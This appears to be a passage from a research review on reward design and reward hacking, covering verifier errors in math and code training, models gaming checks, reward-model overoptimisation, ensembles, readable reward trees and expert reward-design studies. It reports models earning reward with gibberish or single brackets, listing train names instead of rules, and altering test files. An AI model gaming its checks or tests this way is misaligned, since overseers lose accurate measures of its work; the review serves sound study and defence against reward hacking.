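Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, made that comparison for mathematics. They first measured how often each kind of checker was wrong before any training. When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. For example, a rule may not recognise that 180 minutes equals 3 hours. Such rejections became more common with stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

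The researchers then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, using only the rule in one run. In two other runs, a second language model with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed the answers that the rule had rejected. One reviewer was a general model, and the other was the same model after extra training on checking answers. The extra training raised the share of correct answers it recognised among the rejected ones from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. A further run used xVerify, a model that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

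| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 score | Did training exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 15.3% | No |
| Rule and general reviewer | 20.4% | No |
| Rule and specially trained reviewer | 17.8% | Yes |
| xVerify | 21.7% | No |

After about 450 rounds with the specially trained reviewer, the reward jumped while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, and the reviewer accepted both. With xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that writes out its reasoning is easier to mislead because odd text in the answer can steer that reasoning.

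Nothing exploited the rule in this way, but the model scored higher when trained with the general reviewer. Its average across six benchmarks peaked at 57.3 with the reviewer and 55.0 with the rule alone, and more training with the rule did not close the gap. The reviewer gave the model credit for correct answers that the rule had wrongly rejected.

The general reviewer could also be fooled. When the researchers showed it answers consisting only of meaningless symbols, it accepted 23.6% of them. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to exploit this flaw, so a stronger model might find it.

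A later experiment had the opposite result, with training exploiting the hand-written rules but not the language model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used software gates that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible feature combinations, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score.

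They trained the model on this exact score and on several substitutes. Before training, its true score was 0.73.

| Reward used in training | Final true score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.87 | 2 |
| Language model identifies the named features | 0.87 | 1 |
| Rule: is the allow-or-block decision right? | 0.71 | 1 |
| Rule: does the explanation include the features that matter? | 0.69 | 1 |
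| Rule: are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.65 | 2 |

The last rule doesn't penalize naming unnecessary features, so the model named more of them. In one run, the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. Suppose only three features matter and the model names those three plus five others. The rule gives full marks, but the exact score is about 0.55 because five of the eight are irrelevant. The rule that checks only the decision failed because almost every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

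The language model in this experiment only listed the features named in each explanation, and the exact formula then calculated the reward. Its success in one run is weak evidence of how well a judge would work if it had to assess the overall quality of an answer.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, rewards that gave explanations too much credit did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that gave too little. A model can learn to exploit undeserved credit, while undeserved rejection mostly wastes training. The mathematics experiment fits this pattern, since wrongly rejecting correct answers slowed learning and accepting gibberish ruined it. The size of the damage is less certain. In ten repeats with different models and software, the rule about sufficient features lowered the final true score by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs.

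### How models game fixed checks

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed checks comes from tasks where a model can pass without doing what the designer wanted. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. The check tested only whether the answer put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

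GPT-5-mini did this 0 times at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 times at the medium setting and 84 times at the highest. Across all the models, the researchers counted 40 such answers in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. They found none from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they class as trained without reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

Those models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two identical models with different checks. With the original check, the model increasingly earned reward without finding a rule. The other check renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a rule about red cars still worked but a list of train names did not. With this check, the gap between reward and real success stayed near zero. The better check was still a fixed program and did not need a longer list of criteria.

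Tests for computer code have similar gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes every time, so these errors do not average out during training as random noise would.

To see how the errors affect a model, Zhang trained small models on the same programming tasks with two sets of tests, one with about 3 tests per task and the other with about 105. The smaller set inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. In the main experiment, about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real mistakes, while the rest failed the larger set for reasons that did not clearly show an error.

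Yet the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The model seems to have collected reward for errors it would have made anyway, without learning to seek them out. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so stronger models or longer training might give different results.

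More capable models have gamed tests deliberately. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a post that collects cases from early 2025, describes models that wrote programs to fit particular tests or altered the files the tests relied on. It cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that OpenAI's o3 tried some form of reward hacking in between 1% and 2% of task attempts.

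Altering the tests is a different problem from satisfying weak ones. A model that can change how its score is calculated could do so whether the score came from a program or a neural network. Checking programs can also contain ordinary bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore proposes attacking the checker with many unusual inputs before training, so that developers find its bugs before the model does.

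### Whether a larger reward model resists better

Learned reward models vary greatly in size, so researchers can test whether more complex ones are harder to exploit. In the classic experiment, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive. They called this model the gold model and treated its score as the true reward.

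The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model against each of these proxies, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Simple formulas described the gold score R in both cases:

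- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. The number α reflects how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

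For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. If β falls to 0.3, the score peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the gold score starts to fall, and a higher peak.

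Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more comparisons led to better gold scores. The size of the language model being trained had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger networks exploited flawed rewards more.

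### Combining several reward models

A developer can also make a learned reward more complex by using several networks together, known as an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points for the part that produces the score. They tested three ways of combining the five scores:

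- take the average
- take the lowest score
- take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores

The method of combining the networks' scores matters when one network makes a mistake. Suppose four networks give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.8. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.8, but the better answer has the higher minimum, 1.8 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts the better answer ahead, 1.8 to 0.

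The experiment used the same gold-model design, but in some runs the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score from the reward models or penalising disagreement among them prevented the decline in true reward, even with the mislabelled data. Averaging their scores did not prevent it with the mislabelled data.

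In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent the decline, and the language model then improved less. The ensembles helped with both small and large reward models, so the benefit did not come only from having more total parameters.

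All three methods use the same five networks, so they are equally complex by most measures, yet averaging gave less protection than the other two. As with rubrics, the rule for combining the scores made a difference that the number of parts cannot explain. Even using the lowest score protects the model only if at least one network avoids the mistake, and networks that share their data and most of their original training may all make it.

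More recent work tries to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activity into the reward model and retrain a small part of that model at every step. In a dialogue task, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary training, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length. The method needs no new human judgments because it learns from the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. But if the reward model already scores a bad answer too highly, this step could strengthen the mistake.

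### Why size alone does not explain resistance

The larger reward models in the experiment by Gao and colleagues were also better at predicting the gold model's choices. The researchers suspected that two reward models with equal prediction error would resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size or training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If they are right, size helps because it makes a reward model more accurate, and a small model could be just as safe if enough data made it as accurate.

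Their design may also favour large networks, because the true reward was a large network of the same general type. When the true reward is simple, such as whether an arithmetic answer equals 42, one line of code captures it perfectly, and a larger network can at best match it.

The evidence on rubric judges is no easier to interpret, because the judge that held up better in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues also agreed with the reference panel more often from the start, on 92% of verdicts compared with 76–82%. A small reward tree, which reaches a score through a series of yes-or-no tests, can also be learned from human judgments, so a learned reward does not have to be a large network.

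The tests of mathematical checkers by Huang, Zeng and colleagues more clearly separate the effect of model size from that of training. The table shows the share of meaningless symbols that each general or mathematics-specialised model accepted as a correct answer.

| Parameters | General model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.4% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion | 8.3% | 29.7% |
| 72 billion | 0.4% | 18.9% |

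Larger mathematics models accepted less nonsense than smaller ones, but even the largest accepted far more than the smallest general model. A version of xVerify with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted 0.2%, less than any model in the table.

Accuracy on ordinary answers does not fully explain which reviewers get exploited either. The reviewer that accepted brackets and gibberish during reinforcement learning had the same number of parameters as the general reviewer and was better at checking ordinary answers. Its extra training had made its verdicts more accurate on average but also made it more likely to pass some unusual answers, which the model being trained then learned to produce.

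## Whether people can foresee what a readable reward will produce

If a reward is a short formula or a small set of rules, a designer might be able to work out which behaviour would score highest and repair the reward before training. Nobody can read a neural network with billions of parameters and work out which behaviour will exploit it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues that interpretable rewards are easier to diagnose and verify, but that simplicity is hard to combine with detailed feedback.

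By this argument, a simple reward could be safer than a complex one even without having fewer faults, if people find its faults in time, so the relevant evidence is how often they do.

### A reward with three leaves

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, developed a learned reward that people can read. It is a reward tree, a series of yes-or-no tests in which every path ends at a leaf with a fixed reward. A tree for a delivery robot might have two tests and three leaves:

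- If the robot is at the loading dock, it earns 3 points per step.
- If it is elsewhere and moving fast, it earns 1 point per step.
- If it is elsewhere and moving slowly or standing still, it earns nothing.

Anyone can see that the dock gives the highest reward per step. But a policy's return is the sum of each leaf's reward multiplied by the number of steps the robot spends there, and the environment limits that number. The table compares two policies over 20 steps in made-up environments.

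| Environment | Go straight to the dock | Drive around fast |
|---|---|---|
| Dock is five fast steps away | 5 × 1 + 15 × 3 = 50 | 20 |
| A door on the way takes 12 slow steps to open | 12 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 14 | 20 |
| No door, but the run ends after one step at the dock | 5 × 1 + 3 = 8 | 20 |

With the door in the way, the best policy never goes to the dock. If the run ends at the dock, the best policy drives around for 19 steps and enters the dock on the last step, scoring 22 points. The reward is the same in all three cases, so a designer who read only the tree could not tell which behaviour to expect.

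### How a tree is learned from comparisons

In Bewley and Lecue's method, a person watches recorded runs two at a time and judges which is better, and the algorithm turns these judgments into an estimated score for each run. Because the judgments don't identify which steps earned the person's approval, the algorithm divides each run's score equally among its steps. The reward at a leaf is the average of these shares over all the steps that fall into it.

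The algorithm then grows the tree one test at a time, choosing the test that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. Finally, it prunes the tree, weighing how well each size predicts the person's judgments against a penalty for each leaf that keeps the tree small enough to read.

Dividing the score equally among steps can cause errors. Suppose every approved run of the delivery robot spends ten steps in a corridor and then ten at the dock, and has an estimated score of 20. Each step gets 1 point, whether in the corridor or at the dock. Separating the two places would not improve the fit, so the robot could earn full reward by staying in the corridor. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, because the robot is rewarded for something that merely accompanies success.

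### What reading the trees revealed

Bewley and Lecue tested their method on four small control tasks, using 600 to 620 comparisons for each, or about an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained directly on that reward. The method worked well on two of the four tasks when 62 people compared recorded runs instead.

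In one of the failures, a simulated car was supposed to drive to a goal but sometimes made no move towards it. The first tests in its tree sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but tests further down penalised leaving a narrow band around the starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal. These later tests reflected an accident of the data. The car always started facing right, so it succeeded most often when the goal lay straight ahead, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving forwards along that band. The researchers presented this as a diagnosis of a policy that had already failed, but a careful reader could have questioned the reward for facing away from the goal before any policy was trained on it.

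In two other cases, a single person gave feedback while the agent learned. One agent had to reach food in a maze, but the high-reward area extended past the food's edges, so the agent sometimes stopped short of it. The other had to land a spacecraft, but its reward tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so it crashed. Both agents' true performance declined after the feedback ended, even though they scored well on the learned reward.

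Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training fixed both problems. The maze's high-reward area shrank to fit inside the food, and the lander's new tree penalised fast descent. The improvement came from giving the person more time to react to the agent's behaviour, and did not require anyone to read the tree.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, tested trees of about 20 leaves against neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. Both learned a reward from comparisons that a program again made using a known true reward. The researchers measured how much performance each learned reward lost, on a scale where 0% matches training on the true reward and 100% is no better than random behaviour. The trees' median loss was 12% for flying in formation, 4% for chasing another aircraft and 5% for landing. Neural networks did better on all three,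 losing 0% in formation and 1.4% in landing. The gap generally narrowed when the comparisons were fewer or less reliable.

In the formation and landing tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks, but the policies trained on them were worse. A reward that agrees better with people's judgments about recorded runs is therefore not always better to train on.

The researchers also examined their best tree for the chasing task, which had 17 leaves. It correctly gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50, and the trained policy broke that limit in only 8 of 500 runs. They traced the low reward to 30 steps in four recorded runs and to 49 comparisons, all of which the run that flew too low had lost. They knew of no way to get such a compact explanation from a neural network.

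The same tree had visible faults. The true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the tree had no test for any distance below 43.3. One leaf's reward was based on a single step from one run, and some tests used quantities that the true reward ignored. Yet policies trained on this tree did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the extra tests made learning easier. A reader could see where the tree differed from the true reward but not which differences would do harm.

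### Where trees stop being readable

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, made reward trees that can be trained like neural networks. Each test gives a probability of going left or right, so training can adjust all the tests and leaves together. The finished tree can give a hard output, which uses only the most likely leaf, so a reader can trace the reward through a few decisions. It can also give a soft output, which averages all the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, and has no single path to trace.

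One of their experiments used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright while staying within a section of track. In the recorded runs, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of that section. The learned tree had four leaves and tested the pole's angle, but had no clear test for the cart's position.

Ordinary training would not have revealed this. Policies trained on the hard output scored the maximum of 200 when they started near the centre, but only about 8 when they started near the end of the section, where policies trained on the true reward scored 172. A neural network reward led to the same failure with no visible sign beforehand. However, Kalra and Brown knew what to look for because they already knew that their recordings were biased in this way, which a designer with an unfamiliar dataset would not know.

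They also found a fault before training in the Atari game Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The tree gave full reward when a shot seemed about to hit an enemy and none once it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the tree appeared not to distinguish the two. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. So did policies trained on a neural network reward, which had shown no sign of a problem beforehand.

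In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the tree gave reward for bricks that were already gone instead of for hitting one. That is also the wrong reward, but it led to behaviour that looked right.

How easy these trees are to read depends on what their tests measure as well as on how many tests there are. Each test for the Atari games was a small neural network, so the researchers sorted game images by how likely the test was to send them left, then compared the two extremes. This was manageable with four leaves. When they used a 16-leaf tree to recognise handwritten digits, they could see some patterns but found it hard to tell exactly how the tree sorted the images. The 17-leaf flying tree was easier to follow because its tests compared named quantities, such as altitude, with fixed numbers.

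In both Atari games, the best tree with soft outputs had a higher average score than the best tree with hard outputs (83.5 versus 51.5 in Breakout, and 237 versus 189 in Beam Rider), though scores varied widely between runs. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard outputs make the reward too sparse to learn from. If so, the designer has to give up some readability to train a good policy.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

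In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who know reinforcement learning can write a correct reward for a small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should eat as often as possible during 200 steps, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

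Thirty people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents and watch the results. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so it could be written as a tree with four leaves. One simple, correct reward gave 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

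The food and water could be in any two corners, and the reward had to work in every layout. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and found that 53% of the rewards failed in at least one layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward shows how this can happen.

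| Agent's condition | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The participant's rewards can make staying beside the water and never eating the best policy, even though they sensibly give the worst condition the lowest reward and the best condition the highest. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that travels between food and water averages about 0.6 per step when the two are three steps apart. At nine steps, the longest distance on the smaller grid, it becomes thirsty before reaching the food on about 61% of trips and has to turn back. Its average then falls to about 0.4, less than it would earn by staying beside the water.

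When choosing their numbers, 83% of participants considered how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason for the incorrect rewards. The designers could read every number, but most rated each condition separately, and the optimal behavior depends on how the rewards add up.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same difficulty. A self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than a parked car even though the crash penalty looks severe. Driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

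#### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

The widely quoted figure that 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards refers to 15 of 22 people. Booth and colleagues counted only those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They tested all of each person's rewards with three standard learning algorithms. A person had overfitted if an earlier reward clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

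A reward can have the right optimum and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from. This failure differs from an exploit, but it also makes it harder for a designer to predict what training will produce. In a separate experiment with 5,196 four-number rewards, the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, which gives later rewards less weight. The rankings of the rewards under the two settings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

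#### What the study shows about short rewards

The experiment shows that the designer of a short, fully readable reward can fail to foresee which behavior maximizes it, even in a tiny environment. It cannot show whether a reward with two numbers or twenty would have been safer, because every participant set exactly four.

The results also give some support to simpler rewards. The correct reward needed only two values, but 97% of participants added distinctions meant to guide the agent. Some of those distinctions created the incentive to stay beside the water. A reward this simple was possible because the researchers had chosen a goal that a single yes-or-no test could capture.

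Participants could watch trained agents, so the study did not test prediction from reading alone. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft, without training any agents. The practitioners had a description of every term and could watch 15 pairs of landings, with an expert's preference marked for each pair, and see how their reward scored both landings.

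Five people had only this information, and agents trained on their finished rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a number summarising how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and their agents succeeded 63% of the time. With so few people the averages are imprecise, but they suggest that checking a reward against examples helps even when its terms are clear.

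In the earlier experiment by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. Their rate of choosing rewards that produced good policies rose by 41% when they saw the same kind of agreement score.

### What a simple reward cannot express

A designer might predict perfectly which behavior a reward makes optimal and still be unable to write a reward that makes the desired behavior optimal. Markov rewards depend only on the current situation, the action and what follows immediately, with no memory of earlier steps. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, however many terms the designer uses. One such task is to move across a grid always in the same direction, where any direction will do.

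A smaller case shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer wants it to turn left in one room and right in the other, but does not mind which room gets which turn. A Markov reward gives each turn in each room its own value, and a policy's return is the sum of the values of its two turns, after any discounting.

The two acceptable policies are left-then-right and right-then-left. Together they use each of the four turns once, and so do the two unacceptable policies, left-left and right-right, so both pairs have the same total return. If each acceptable policy earns the highest possible return, say 10, the unacceptable pair also totals 20. Neither unacceptable policy can earn more than 10, so each earns exactly 10, and all four policies are optimal.

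A reward that depends on the previous turn solves this because it can be given only when the next turn differs. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, whose rewards depend on what has happened so far, can express an ordering of this kind. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events, can too. But when neither the policies nor the environment involves chance, it can only sort policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three from best to worst. More expressive rewards are also harder to read, because the reader has to follow a sequence of events instead of checking one situation at a time.

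Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In the food-and-water study, however, one simple reward did work in every layout, and the experts' difficulty was finding it.

In a small, fully known environment, the designer may not need to foresee what a reward will produce. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that, given a description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies for their participants' rewards. Both approaches need a complete model of the environment, which designers rarely have for a robot outside the laboratory or a language model talking to the public.

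#### Fewer leaves, larger errors

A small tree is also less precise, because it gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. For example, in a corridor with 100 positions, the true reward could be 1 at the last position and 0 elsewhere. A tree with two leaves might give a reward of 1 at any of the last five positions. It would be wrong at four of them, and anyone reading it could see that the robot may stop up to four steps short.

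A more expressive reward could store a separate value for every position. If its only error is giving 2 points at position 37, it fits the true reward better than the simpler one, which has four errors. But the best policy under it is to stay at position 37, much further from the goal, and a reader has to check 100 values to notice. With ten quantities at ten levels each, the reader would have to check ten billion combinations. Adding detail to a reward improves its average accuracy, but a single high value in the wrong place can determine the optimum.

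### Repairing the faults that people find

Supporters of readable rewards can reply that a bad optimum does no harm if the designer foresees it. The designer can fix the two-leaf corridor reward just by shrinking its high-reward area, and can increase the crash penalty. Even serious failures may have small causes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that correcting the reward for just a few steps may be enough to restore the best behaviour.

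However, that method finds those steps only after training a policy on the flawed reward. Its correction is a neural network, so the repaired reward is not fully readable even if the original was.

Designers also tend to find faults by watching agents. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 22 had refined their most recent reward by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching a trained agent. Only two had used it to score example runs. Seven had seen an agent use a loophole and changed the reward to remove it.

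*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* presents a method for reducing this guesswork. The designer answers questions about which outcomes are better, and the method keeps only the weights that are consistent with every answer so far. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so a short reward takes less work to check.

Newer systems use language models to write rewards as readable code. The code helps to decide what to change next, but these systems still rely on training to find out what it produces. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the language model a record of how each component's value changed during training and prompts it for an improved reward. *ROOT* (2026) records a prediction of how each change to the reward will affect behaviour, then trains a policy and records the result. It also keeps failed attempts for use in later revisions.

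Training can miss faults too, because it tests a reward only in the situations the designer sets up. The CartPole policies looked perfect from the usual starting position, and only the tree showed that the cart's position was missing. In the food-and-water study, a designer who tested only neighbouring corners would have found no fault in at least 11 of the 16 rewards that failed in opposite corners.
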